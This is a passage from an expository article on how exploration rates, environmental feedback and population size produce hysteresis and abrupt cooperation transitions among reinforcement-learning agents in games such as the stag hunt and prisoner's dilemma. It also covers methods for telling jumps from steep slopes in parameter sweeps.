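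The theorem establishes only that such games exist, but a second result helps to identify them. Leonardos and Piliouras considered two agents with separate exploration rates and plotted all the resting points for every combination of the two rates. In games like the stag hunt, where both agents prefer the same outcome, the resulting surface has two disconnected pieces. If either agent explores enough, the pair leaves the upper piece and can't return to it. When exploration ends, the pair settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium where both agents take the action with the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

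In the stag hunt above, cooperating with a partner who chooses at random with equal odds earns 2 and defecting earns 2.5, so exploration leads to defection even though both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. In a game where the safer action is also the better one for both, the same period of exploration would move a pair from the worse outcome to the better one.

The surface is connected when the agents disagree about which outcome is best. In the battle of the sexes, for example, both agents want to coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome. The pair can end up at either one, depending on when and how much each agent explores. So in these games, the final exploration rates aren't enough to predict the result.

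Leonardos and Piliouras also ran the equations on a two-agent game with ten actions each and random payoffs. They started the agents near each of the 100 possible pairs of actions, then raised exploration and lowered it again. Before the rise, the runs settled at many different outcomes. At peak exploration, the agents in every run chose almost evenly among their actions, and after exploration was lowered, every run reached the same outcome. That outcome happened to be the best one in this game, but heavy exploration doesn't guarantee a good outcome, even though it erases the effect of the starting point.

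### Hysteresis as a tool

If a temporary change can move a population permanently, someone could make that change deliberately. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) develops this idea for two-player games with smooth Q-learners. An ordinary incentive scheme has to keep rewarding agents for acting against their short-term interests. The paper's hysteresis mechanism changes a condition only until the population moves, then restores the original condition.

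In an example from Yang and colleagues, two agents each choose between two actions and earn nothing unless they match. Matching on the first action pays 10 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, while matching on the second pays 5 and 4. The agents begin close to matching on the second action, with exploration rates of 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Yang and colleagues then raise only agent 1's exploration rate until just one resting point remains, which happens at a rate of about 1.5, as calculated from the payoffs. When the rate returns to 1, agent 1 chooses the first action 99.7 percent of the time, up from 5 percent before the rate was raised.

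If both agents then stopped exploring, the mechanism would leave them with a total of 12 rather than 9, but agent 2 would get 2 rather than 4.

Mechanisms that leave some exploration switched on at the end can earn agents more than any Nash equilibrium would. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, agents with an exploration rate of δ = 1 cooperate 27 percent of the time and earn 1.54 points each, compared with 1 point if nobody explores. In games with several resting points, the designer must also choose a path of exploration rates that leads to the desired one.

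A flat tax shrinks all payoffs by the same proportion, which is mathematically equivalent to raising the exploration rate. Yang and colleagues use this equivalence to show that a tax can improve welfare by destabilising a bad equilibrium. However, a tax can also destabilise a good equilibrium. In the worked stag hunt with δ = 0.2, a flat tax above about 38 percent would end cooperation, and repealing the tax wouldn't restore cooperation.

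This depends on knowing the payoffs well enough to locate the folds, the points at which an equilibrium disappears. If a designer raises exploration too little, the intervention has no lasting effect. If the designer misjudges which equilibrium is risk-dominant, it leaves the population permanently worse off.

### When defection can ruin the environment

The stag hunt has two stable outcomes because of its payoffs, but a prisoner's dilemma can acquire two from its surroundings. Barfuss and colleagues demonstrated bistability with such a model, and *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives its details.

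Two agents share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state they play a public goods game in which cooperating costs 5 and the pool is multiplied by 1.2. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 2. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses in that step. In the degraded state, both agents lose 5 points per step whatever they do, and the chance of recovery is 1 percent per step.

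The risk of collapse gives agents a reason not to defect only if they care about the future. If the partner cooperates, defecting raises an agent's expected immediate reward from 1 to 2.2, after allowing for the risk of collapse, but it also adds 0.1 to the chance of losing the future benefits of prosperity. If G is the value of those benefits and γ is the discount factor, cooperating is better when 0.1 × γG > 1.2, or γG > 12. If the partner defects, the same reasoning gives γG > 13.

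These two conditions are almost the same, so the partner's current action hardly matters. What matters is that G depends on how both agents will behave later. Prosperity is worth more if it will last and both agents will use it well. The payoffs and transition chances give

G = 6 / (1 − 0.99γ) if both always cooperate

G = 4 / (1 − 0.79γ) if both always defect

Cooperation and defection each create the conditions that sustain them. At γ = 0.75, γG is 17.5 for cooperators and 7.4 for defectors. Cooperators keep cooperating because they have something worth protecting, while defectors expect the environment to collapse soon anyway and so have little reason to cooperate.

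Barfuss and colleagues model the learning with equations they call collective reinforcement learning dynamics. Each agent repeatedly multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of that action's estimated long-run advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. As in smooth Q-learning, the agents behave as if they gathered unlimited experience between updates, so the same starting point always leads to the same outcome.

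The boundary between full defection and full cooperation is very sharp. Barfuss set γ to 0.75, let agent 2 begin by cooperating 95 percent of the time and varied agent 1's starting probability of cooperating. Both agents ended in full defection when agent 1 started at 0.1647584, but in full cooperation when it started at 0.1647587, a difference too small for any realistic measurement of a learning agent to detect.

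Learning near the boundary also took about ten times as long as when agent 1 began close to full cooperation, and about four times as long as when it began close to full defection. The two paths nearest the boundary seemed to have converged after about 180 steps. They stayed there for more than 200 steps, with both agents cooperating roughly 61 percent of the time, and then separated. An observer would have seen two apparently stable populations behaving identically until shortly before one cooperated fully and the other defected fully.

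All parameters were fixed in these runs. Paths that start close to the boundary first move towards the unstable resting point, at about 61 percent cooperation for both agents, and slow down as they pass it. Slowing near a fold has a related mathematical cause and is the reason to look for rising variance and autocorrelation before a shift.

### Varying how much the agents care about the future

Barfuss then ran the equations at 31 discount factors, each from the same 250 random starts. In these runs, the mean outcome rose smoothly across the bistable range, but the median outcome and the rewards jumped. A pair that always defects spends about 95 percent of its time in the degraded environment and averages −4.8 points per step, while a pair that always cooperates averages 1.

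The formulas for G give a wider bistable range than the 0.7 to 0.85 that the random starts suggested. Full cooperation is stable above γ = 0.67, and full defection remains stable up to γ = 0.91. Near each end of the range, one of the outcomes attracts only a small set of starting points, so random starts mostly miss it. A population already at that outcome would still stay there.

To test for hysteresis, Barfuss also changed the discount factor γ within a single run, raising it from 0.6 to almost 0.9 in steps of 0.005 and then lowering it again while the agents kept learning. The agents defected until γ reached about 0.83 and then switched suddenly to cooperation. As γ fell, they kept cooperating until it reached about 0.71.

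The agents in the earlier runs had no exploration term, and their probabilities ended up so close to zero or one that they barely moved when conditions changed. This run therefore used agents that kept exploring a little. They learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates future reward from the action the agent will actually take next. Solving for the resting points with that amount of exploration gives folds at the same two values, 0.71 and 0.83. Exploration narrowed the bistable range from both ends because it weakened strong habits of cooperation and of defection.

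Barfuss chose the exploration rate by trial and error, so the run shows that learning agents can exhibit hysteresis in this environment, but not how common hysteresis is among learners with other settings.

### Feedback that reinforces and feedback that corrects

An environment that responds to behaviour doesn't always produce two stable outcomes. The direction of the response matters, as Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, show for Q-learners on networks. Their agents play their neighbours and share a resource n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). The resource changes at the rate

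dn/dt = n(1 − n) × [θx − (1 − x)]

where x is the cooperation level and θ is the strength of cooperators' effect on the resource relative to defectors'. The resource grows when x exceeds 1/(1 + θ). That is 91 percent cooperation for θ = 0.1, 50 percent for θ = 1 and 33 percent for θ = 2.

In the reinforcing version, cooperation is the better choice when the resource is abundant, and defection is better when it is depleted. If a population starts with little cooperation and a poor resource, both decline, while a better start leads to high cooperation and abundance. Raising θ lets more starting points reach high cooperation and abundance, but the worst start still ended in depletion at θ = 2.

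In the corrective version, abundance makes defection more tempting and scarcity favours cooperation. Populations with different initial habits drifted towards similar intermediate levels of cooperation. An earlier model in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Promote Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) has the same corrective feedback and varies the number of neighbours, k. Under one update rule, and when temptation is strong enough, everyone cooperates at low k. At higher k, cooperation is partial and the resource is abundant. At still higher k, cooperation remains partial and the resource is partly depleted. The formulas for cooperation on either side of each threshold give the same value there, so the level of cooperation changes slope but doesn't jump. With weaker temptation, no equilibrium is stable above the threshold.

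The outcome can also depend on how quickly the environment responds. Wang and colleagues started populations with little cooperation and varied the speed of the resource's response. With corrective feedback and a slow resource, the agents had time to adapt, and the system settled at an intermediate level. When the resource responded 20 times faster than the fastest of these slower cases, it fell to zero in the first round of learning. The agents later learned to cooperate, but none of the resource was left to restore, so it never recovered.

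Some of that permanence comes from how the simulation advances time. In the continuous equation, n approaches zero without reaching it, so a small remainder could always regrow. The simulation runs in discrete rounds, so a large loss can push n below zero, which counts as permanent depletion. This is realistic for a fish stock, which can die out completely, but may not be for trust between agents, which might recover.

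The evidence for the reinforcing case is also weaker than for the corrective one. Wang and colleagues checked their mean-field approximation against simulations of networks with corrective feedback and found a typical error of about one percentage point. Their results on starting points under reinforcing feedback come from the approximation alone. The approximation leaves out small random differences, which matter most near the boundary between two outcomes.

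### Why exploration sometimes rescues cooperation

Exploration permanently ended cooperation in the stag hunt, but it promotes cooperation in a game studied by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5 percent chance of recovery at each step.

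Their agents follow a smooth learning equation with the same balance as before. Writing z for ln(x/(1 − x)), the equation is

dz/dt = D − δz

where D is now the difference in long-run value between cooperating and defecting, including future rewards. Exploration makes an agent's preferences fade over a time of about 1/δ unless current rewards keep renewing them. Without exploration, an agent adds up every past advantage, so a long history of defecting can outweigh new incentives for a long time. This explains why Barfuss needed exploring agents to see hysteresis.

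At a discount factor of 0.9, Geng and colleagues found both a cooperative and a defecting outcome when the exploration rate δ was 0.5, with about half of all starting points leading to cooperation. At δ = 1.5, all starting points led to cooperation. At δ = 3 and δ = 5.5, exploration was strong enough to undermine cooperation. These rates look high compared with those in the stag hunt because D adds up rewards over many future steps and reaches almost 24 when both agents cooperate.

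Their payoffs make it possible to locate the thresholds between these settings. If both agents cooperate with probability x, the advantage of cooperating is approximately

D = −1 + 2.48x² / (0.72 − 0.62x²)

Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and it preserves the environment only if the partner cooperates too. As δ rises, agents in the defecting state cooperate more often, until this state meets the unstable state at δ ≈ 0.9, where both agents cooperate about 40 percent of the time. The defecting state then vanishes, and the pair jumps to almost full cooperation. Cooperation is the only stable outcome until δ reaches about 2, when a second stable state appears in which the agents choose almost evenly between cooperating and defecting. At δ ≈ 4.7 the cooperative state vanishes as well, and cooperation drops from about 98 percent to 51 percent.

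The two games differ in which action is better when the partner acts almost at random. In the stag hunt, cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than 67 percent of the time. In the game that Geng and colleagues studied, the threshold is about 48 percent. Exploration pushes agents towards cooperating half the time, and at that level defecting is better in the stag hunt but cooperating is better in the other game.

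When agents behave alike and are equally likely to cooperate or defect, exploration favors neither action, so payoffs alone determine which way the population moves. If cooperating is better at that point, the population can cross from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating but never back, however exploration changes. If defecting is better, it can cross only the other way. A strong burst of exploration that fades slowly therefore leaves the population favoring whichever action is better against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect.

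Even within a single environment, a small change in the discount factor γ can change the outcome of a burst of exploration. In the ecological public good, the unstable state lies at 61 percent cooperation when γ is 0.75 and at 40 percent when γ is 0.80. It passes 50 percent at γ ≈ 0.78, so a burst of exploration should leave the agents defecting just below that value and cooperating just above it. To predict which will happen, a forecaster needs to know what the agents would earn near an even mix of cooperation and defection. That information is rarely available from a population that has settled into one or the other.

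## How can a parameter sweep tell a jump from a steep slope?

A parameter sweep is a set of runs that differ only in the value of one or more control parameters. Researchers usually plot the average cooperation level against the parameter, but that plot can't show whether a steep part is a jump. Widely spaced parameter values make a slope look like a jump, and averaging runs that end in different states at the same value smooths a jump into a slope. Telling the two apart takes more runs, with more closely spaced values, different starting points, larger populations and longer run times.

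The steep part may also be a smooth crossover, in which behaviour changes quickly but there is no threshold. For example, suppose softmax learners play a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, but they receive a bonus for cooperating. At an exploration rate of 0.01, cooperation rises from 1 to 99 percent as the bonus goes from about 0.95 to about 1.05. A sweep that tested only those two values would show almost full defection followed by almost full cooperation.

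| Test | Smooth crossover | Continuous transition | Discontinuous transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer spacing | Largest step keeps shrinking | Largest step keeps shrinking, but slowly | Largest step stops shrinking |
| Distribution over runs | One peak | One peak, plus any runs where cooperation died out by chance | Two peaks with few runs between them |
| High and low starts | Same outcome | Same outcome after a long wait | Different outcomes over a range of values |
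| Sweeping up, then down | Paths coincide | Paths coincide if the sweep is very slow | Paths differ even in slow sweeps |
| More agents | Slope stays the same | Slope steepens, with no lasting gap | Slope steepens and the gap remains |
| Longer runs | Little change | Slow settling near the threshold | Either state can last, with rare switches |

### Finer spacing and two peaks

The test that takes the least compute is to add parameter values around the steepest part. In the crossover above, bonuses of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 give cooperation levels of 27, 50 and 73 percent, so the apparent jump is a steep slope.

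A continuous transition can look like a jump unless the sweep uses much finer steps. For imitators on Szabó and Fáth's lattice, suppose the cooperation level were proportional to (1.07277 − b)^0.583 all the way from a temptation of b = 1.00. In steps of 0.05, cooperation would fall to half its starting level at 1.05 and to zero at 1.10. In steps of 0.005, the last level above zero would be 15 percent of the starting level, and in steps of 0.0005 it would be 4 percent. Each tenfold refinement would remove about three quarters of the apparent gap, whereas at a true jump the gap would stop shrinking.

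The next test is to plot the distribution of individual runs. Zhao and colleagues did this near their threshold and found two peaks, with runs moving from the high one to the low one as the temptation rose. In a crossover, a single peak would have moved across the middle.

This test needs enough runs to observe the rarer outcome. If that outcome occurs in 10 percent of runs, the chance of never seeing it is 35 percent with ten runs and 4 percent with thirty.

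Physicists often summarise the shape of the distribution with a number called the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨x⁴⟩ / (3⟨x²⟩²)

where x is the cooperation level and the angle brackets stand for averages. If every run has the same level, U is 2/3. If half the runs have a level of 0.8 and the rest have none, ⟨x²⟩ is 0.32, ⟨x⁴⟩ is 0.205 and U falls to 1/3. A dip in U at some parameter value therefore suggests two peaks.

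Two peaks don't always mean a jump, because near a continuous transition, accidental extinctions of cooperators can create a second peak at zero. Averaging over time can also hide two real peaks. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) simulated pairs of Q-learners that never stopped exploring. At some settings, a pair kept to one pattern of play for a long time, then switched to another. The average over such a run can lie between two levels even if the pair spent hardly any time there, so an experimenter should also record the level at many separate moments.

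### Different starts and both directions

To test for bistability, the experimenter starts some runs from high cooperation and others from low cooperation. For Q-learners, this means choosing the initial estimates as well as the initial actions. Meylahn and Schäfer used ten starts at each parameter setting. One gave every action the highest possible estimate, and another the lowest. Three used the estimates that belong to known equilibria, and five were random. They counted a parameter setting as settled only if, after 200 million rounds, the ten runs differed by less than 5 percentage points in the share of time spent on each of five main strategies.

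The main sweep covered only learning and exploration rates where runs mostly passed this check. That makes sense for measuring long-run averages, but someone looking for jumps should also examine the settings where runs fail it. Disagreement between starts could mean that both outcomes are stable, or that the runs need more time.

On a grid, how the cooperators are arranged also matters. In the bistable range that Zhao and colleagues studied, cooperation recovered if a large enough cluster of cooperators survived the early losses. The cluster then spread over tens of millions of steps. A larger grid has more places where such a cluster could survive, so the share of runs that recover may depend on grid size. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare grid sizes, and they calculated their hysteresis loop with a pair approximation rather than simulating it.

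In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, Saif and Gade (2009) simulated a loop. They used Nowak and May's model with a temptation of 1.83, but let each agent update with probability p at each step. Everyone ends up defecting when p is low, while cooperators and defectors coexist when p is close to 1.

Saif and Gade raised and lowered p in steps of 0.005 on a 200 × 200 grid. They always kept 0.05 percent of agents cooperating so that cooperation could not die out permanently. The cooperation level followed a different path as p rose than as it fell.

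The loop narrowed when Saif and Gade waited longer at each parameter value, which could happen with either a steep slope or a jump. A population near a continuous threshold responds slowly, so a fast sweep produces a loop even without a jump. Near a jump, random fluctuations can push the population into the other state early, and a longer wait gives them more time to do so. Repeating the sweep at several speeds helps, but Saif and Gade also based their case for a jump on a dip in the Binder cumulant and on how the threshold moved with grid size.

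### More agents

Finite-size scaling is the study of how a transition changes with the size of the system. Suppose a hypothetical population has two states, with average cooperation levels of 0.3 and 0.7, that are equally likely at the threshold. Moving the control parameter by Δ from the threshold gives each agent a small push towards one state. These pushes add up, so the odds of finding the population in the high state are exp(0.4 × N × Δ), where N is the number of agents. Chance variation around each level has a standard deviation of 1/√N.

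The table compares this jump with an invented crossover that has the same average curve at N = 100. "Width" is the parameter range over which the average makes the middle 80 percent of its rise. "Runs in the middle" is the share of runs with a level between 0.4 and 0.6 at the centre of that range.

| Agents | Jump: width | Jump: runs in the middle | Crossover: width | Crossover: runs in the middle |
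|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 16% | 0.110 | 68% |
| 400 | 0.027 | 2% | 0.110 | 95% |
| 1,600 | 0.007 | below 0.01% | 0.110 | above 99.9% |

With 100 agents, the jump and the crossover have identical averages and differ only in the distribution of runs. With 1,600 agents, the jump is sixteen times as steep and almost no runs lie in the middle, while the crossover is as gradual as before.

The invented jump follows a rule that *Finite-size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions* (de Oliveira, da Luz and Fiore, 2018) derived and tested on models of chemical reactions, opinions and competing particles. The threshold measured in a finite system differs from the true one by an amount proportional to 1/N, so an experimenter can plot the measured thresholds against 1/N and extend the line to 1/N = 0. For the competing particles, this method gave a threshold of 50.51 to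 50.55, compared with an earlier estimate of 50.96 from a single grid size.

Their earlier paper, *Generic finite size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions into absorbing states* (2015), proposes the same rule for jumps into a state that the system can't leave, such as full defection among imitators. Saif and Gade's measured thresholds fit the rule well, falling on a straight line when plotted against 1/N. The line gave a threshold of p = 0.868 for an infinite grid. On a 60 × 60 grid, cooperators survived to the end of the simulation only when p was about 0.905 or higher.

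A continuous transition also becomes steeper as the population grows, so steepening rules out a crossover but doesn't show that the transition is a jump. According to *Critical behavior of nonequilibrium models with infinitely many absorbing states*, size affects a continuous transition only through the distance to the threshold multiplied by L^(1/ν), where L is the width of the grid and ν depends on the type of transition. In two dimensions, ν is about 0.73 for the directed percolation class. Quadrupling the number of agents doubles L, which makes the range of parameter values over which the transition occurs about 2.6 times narrower, compared with 4 times for a jump.

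Telling those two rates apart requires runs at several population sizes. The gap in cooperation at the threshold is often easier to check. At a continuous threshold of this class, the cooperation level in surviving runs falls by about 40 percent each time the number of agents quadruples, whereas at a jump it levels off above zero.

### A sharp boundary among reactive learners

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, compared learning agents in populations of different sizes. The agents repeatedly play a donation game, and each agent's strategy consists of its reciprocity (the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperated) and its forgiveness (the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected). At each step, every agent calculates which small change to these probabilities would most increase its average payoff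 against the whole population, and moves in that direction. Its learning rate determines how far it moves.

In the main example, the benefit was twice the cost and there were 2,500 agents. The agents ended up always defecting when they all had the same learning rate, but when learning rates varied widely, the population settled near generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and, in this example, forgives about half of all defections.

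An agent gains by cooperating more only with a partner whose reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. In both populations, forgiveness fell to almost zero early on. But in the population with varied learning rates, some slow learners still had high reciprocity at that point. They made cooperation worthwhile for the others, and the population recovered.

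Wolfe and Plotkin varied the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with 25 populations at each setting. A small to intermediate share of the 10-agent populations ended in cooperation across much of the range. With 1,000 agents, populations at the same setting nearly always ended the same way, and a sharp boundary separated the settings that led to cooperation from those that led to defection.

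These agents learn without randomness, so a population's outcome depends entirely on its starting strategies and learning rates. Because these are drawn at random, small populations differ more from one another than large ones do. The differences shrink in proportion to the square root of the population size, so the mixed region should be about ten times narrower with 1,000 agents than with 10. The 1/N rule, which would make it a hundred times narrower, doesn't apply here because it describes systems in a steady state that doesn't depend on where they began.

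The sharp boundary is good evidence of a gap between runs that start at random, but it doesn't show that the defecting state disappears on the cooperative side. Wolfe and Plotkin's equations imply that this state persists there, because cooperating more never raises an individual's payoff when everyone else always defects, however large the benefit. A population that already defects should therefore keep defecting as the ratio rises past the boundary. Wolfe and Plotkin did not sweep the ratio up and down, so the ratio at which an established cooperative population would collapse is unknown.

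Their map also can't be used to test for two peaks, because it records only whether each population ended in cooperation or defection. They counted a population that was still undecided after 50,000 steps as cooperative if its average cooperation exceeded 50 percent. A histogram of the cooperation levels would show whether any populations ended in between.

### Cooperation that outlasts the run

All these tests can fail if the runs are too short. In Wolfe and Plotkin's main example, the population with varied learning rates had almost no forgiveness until about step 4,500, and every agent had reached maximum reciprocity by step 5,800. Someone who stopped at step 4,000 would probably have recorded a failure to cooperate.

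The opposite error is to record cooperation that later collapses, as it did in the runs Goll and colleagues studied. Researchers call such a long-lived temporary state metastable, and the settings of those runs show why it can last for millions of steps. With a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and a discount factor of 0.8, the estimate for cooperating settles at 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15. The temptation payoff is 5, so the correct estimate for defecting is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, and an agent that knew both values would usually defect.

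But suppose the agent's estimate for defecting is still 5. At a temperature of 1, it then defects about once in 22,000 steps. Each defection corrects only 1 percent of the error, raising the estimate by 0.12. The agent's behaviour hardly changes until the two estimates are close, and then cooperation collapses. Each extra point between the estimates makes the collapse take almost three times as long to arrive, so a run ten times as long would reveal it only for gaps about two points wider.

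This delay can create a false threshold in a sweep. In runs of 100,000 steps, Goll and colleagues found that all pairs with a discount factor of 0 settled at about 23 percent cooperation, while some pairs with a discount factor of 0.8 appeared to settle on mutual cooperation. In a sweep of that length, cooperation would seem to become stable somewhere between those two values. Their equations do have a threshold at about 0.75, where steady behaviour gives way to oscillation. But the oscillation starts small and grows as the discount factor rises, so even this change isn't a jump. At a discount factor of 0.97, a pair in the equations can stay near full cooperation for longer than any feasible simulation, although that state isn't a true resting point.

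Goll and colleagues recommend tracking all the Q-values as well as the agents' choices, because a slow drift in one estimate may be the only sign that a state is temporary. Changing the initial estimates also helps. When they set the estimates near 25, the highest total reward possible in this game, the long cooperative phases did not occur. Both actions then earn less than the agents estimated, so the agents keep trying both and correct both estimates.

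### What a sweep costs

An illustrative sweep varies one control parameter from 0 to 1 to locate a threshold to within 0.001. An evenly spaced grid at that resolution has 1,001 values. With 30 runs from high cooperation and 30 from low cooperation at each value, in populations of 100, 400 and 1,600, the sweep needs 180,180 runs. If each run lasts a million steps, every agent updates at each step, and one processor core handles 20 million agent updates per second, the sweep takes about 73 days on that core.

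Adaptive sampling concentrates the runs where the outcome changes. A first pass could test 21 values spaced 0.05 apart. A second could test 11 values spaced 0.01 apart around the steepest part, and a third could test 21 values spaced 0.001 apart within that. Testing these 53 values would take 9,540 runs, or about 4 days. Sweeping up and down through the same values, with 30 loops at each population size and the same wait at each value, would take another 4 days.

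It makes sense to use some of the time saved for longer runs near the threshold, where populations settle most slowly. Making runs ten times longer at the 21 most closely spaced values brings the total for the fixed-value runs to about 18 days. Making every run on the even grid ten times longer would take two years.

Saving computation matters more when several parameters vary. Meylahn and Schäfer tested 13,680 combinations of five parameters, with no more than 20 values of any one parameter. They ran each combination from ten starts for 200 million rounds each, or about 27 trillion rounds in total. Increasing the population can add just as much computation. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents respond to everyone else, so the direct calculation covers every pair of agents. A step with 1,000 agents therefore takes 10,000 times as much work as a step with 10.

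Adaptive sampling can miss a threshold if the first pass is too coarse. For example, cooperation might collapse and recover between two neighbouring sampled values, and the plot would look flat. A few runs at random values outside the steep region reduce this risk. The first pass should also compare runs that start with high and low cooperation, because a bistable range can show up as a difference between them even where average cooperation barely changes.

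## What have sweeps with reinforcement learning agents found?

The best evidence for jumps among learning agents comes from Q-learners that play simple games on a square lattice. Some of these populations change smoothly as one parameter varies, but jump if a second parameter is set differently. Neural-network agents trained in small grid worlds can also behave very differently from one setting to another, but most of these experiments are too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

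### Cheap and costly punishment

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a lattice where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + b, and the cooperator gets −b. Each agent sees only how many of the five agents in its neighbourhood, itself included, cooperated in the last round, so its table of Q-values has six rows and two columns. With b = 0.1, about 47 percent of agents cooperate.

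The experimenters then let cooperators punish. In each round, a cooperator has a 20 percent chance of fining all the defectors next to it. Each fine lowers the defector's payoff by p and the punisher's by c.

When agents lose little payoff by punishing, cooperation rises smoothly as the fine grows. When they lose a lot, small fines lead to less cooperation than no fine, because cooperators keep losing payoff by punishing and learn to defect instead. At c = 0.4, populations with fines of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 ended in almost full defection, while those with fines of 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65 ended in high cooperation. All six started with about half of the agents cooperating, and cooperation declined at first in each.

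The payoffs explain part of this. If each agent adds up what it earns from its four neighbours, defecting against a cooperator gains 0.1 but carries an expected fine of 0.2p. Once p exceeds 0.5, it is better to cooperate with a cooperator but still better to defect against a defector. The game is then a stag hunt, which has two stable outcomes. A higher c puts a cooperator surrounded by defectors at a greater disadvantage, which makes it harder for cooperation to start.

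Zhao and colleagues have better evidence of a jump than the difference between fines of 0.62 and 0.63, which could still be a very steep slope. With p = 1 and c = 0.525, some runs ended in high cooperation and others in almost full defection, depending on the random start. When they raised the cost of punishing from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again, cooperation followed a different path on the way back. They don't report how long they waited at each cost, so slow settling could account for some of the gap between the two paths. They also used only one lattice size. Even so, a slope can't easily explain two different outcomes that persist under the same conditions after at least ten million steps.

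### Reputation

Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reputation using the same lattice and payoffs but no fines. The two outcomes they found at a temptation of b = 0.47 arise because reputation changes what the agents learn from.

An agent's reputation lies between 0 and 1, rising by a fixed step when the agent cooperates and falling by the same step when it defects. The agent learns from a weighted average of its own payoff and its neighbours' average payoff, and the weight on the neighbours' payoff is their average reputation. An agent among defectors therefore learns only from its own payoff, while one among reputable neighbours learns mostly from theirs, which it raises by cooperating.

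Zhao and colleagues estimate that cooperating brings the higher reward when

r > 4b / (1 + 5b)

where r is the average reputation of the neighbours. For b = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.27, and for b = 0.47 it is 0.56. Established cooperators have reputations near 1 and established defectors have reputations near 0, so at b = 0.47 an agent needs three cooperating neighbours out of four before cooperation pays. Below b = 1/3, two are enough. A compact cluster of cooperators can therefore sustain itself under conditions where the same number of scattered cooperators could not.

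The agents' tables also show why the defecting outcome lasts. In populations that collapsed, agents had learned to defect when few of their neighbours cooperated. But their estimates for neighbourhoods with three or more cooperators stayed close to their random starting values, because they hardly ever saw such neighbourhoods. At the study's usual exploration rate of 1 percent, three of five defectors cooperate by chance in the same round about once in 800,000 rounds.

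Each result comes from at least 20 runs, so the two peaks near the transition are good evidence of two stable outcomes, even without a simulated hysteresis loop or a second lattice size.

### Two jumps in one sweep

*Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combined Q-learning with a fixed rule. An agent following the rule cooperates if at least a certain number of its four neighbours cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. The control parameter, ρ, is the rule's share of the mixture.

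Zhao and colleagues mixed rule-followers and learners in two ways. In the first, each agent was a rule-follower or a learner for the whole run. When the rule required three cooperating neighbours, cooperation rose gradually to a peak at about ρ = 0.3 and then declined, and they report no jump. In the second, every agent had a Q-table but followed the rule with probability ρ in each round. Cooperation fell from 75 to 25 percent at ρ ≈ 0.33, and then to almost zero at ρ ≈ 0.41. When the rule required all four neighbours to cooperate, cooperation fell to zero in a single jump at ρ ≈ 0.13.

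The two parts of the mixture depend on each other. At ρ = 0.3, agents acting as learners cooperate when three of the five agents in their neighbourhood cooperated in the last round, which helps produce the cooperative neighbourhoods that the rule requires. At ρ = 0.4, they have learned to defect in the same situation, so the rule's condition is met less often and cooperation becomes even less rewarding.

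Fixed roles may smooth out the change because, by chance, some areas of the lattice contain many rule-followers and others few. Cooperation could therefore collapse at a different value of ρ in each area. Average cooperation would then decline gradually even if it dropped abruptly within individual areas. A map of local cooperation levels at several values of ρ would test this explanation.

This study has the strongest check on population size. Zhao and colleagues repeated the sweep on four lattices, from 100 × 100 (10,000 agents) to 300 × 300 (90,000 agents). The location of the transition and the cooperation levels on either side stayed the same. Near ρ = 0.33, clusters of defectors repeatedly grew and shrank on the smallest lattice, making the cooperation level oscillate, but this oscillation almost disappeared on the largest lattice. A smooth crossover would also stay the same as the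 population grew, but it would not produce the two peaks they found in the distribution of cooperation levels.

| | Punishment | Reputation | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter swept | Fine, cost of punishing | Temptation | Share of the fixed rule |
| Two outcomes at one setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sweep up and then down | Simulated | Calculated | None reported |
| Number of agents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 |

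Longer runs might shift the values of 0.33 and 0.41. The runs with conditional cooperators lasted at least one million steps before measurement began, compared with ten million in the punishment study. In the reputation study, clusters took tens of millions of steps to spread.

The type of transition also depends on details that an outside observer might not notice. Zhao and colleagues tried a softer rule, under which the probability of cooperating rises gradually with the number of cooperating neighbours. This made the transition continuous for a requirement of three neighbours, but introduced a jump for a requirement of two, where there had been none. Under the original rule, only one of the two jumps remained when the temptation was between about 0.12 and 0.18. Above 0.18, the whole population defected whatever the mixture, whereas agents with reputations could reach full cooperation up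 to a temptation of 0.42.

### Learning in groups

In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a lattice where each agent organises a public goods game with its four neighbours and joins the games they organise. Each contribution costs the agent 1 and returns r̂ to every member of the group, so an agent loses by contributing when r̂ is below 1. The agents take into account how many others contributed to the same game in the last round.

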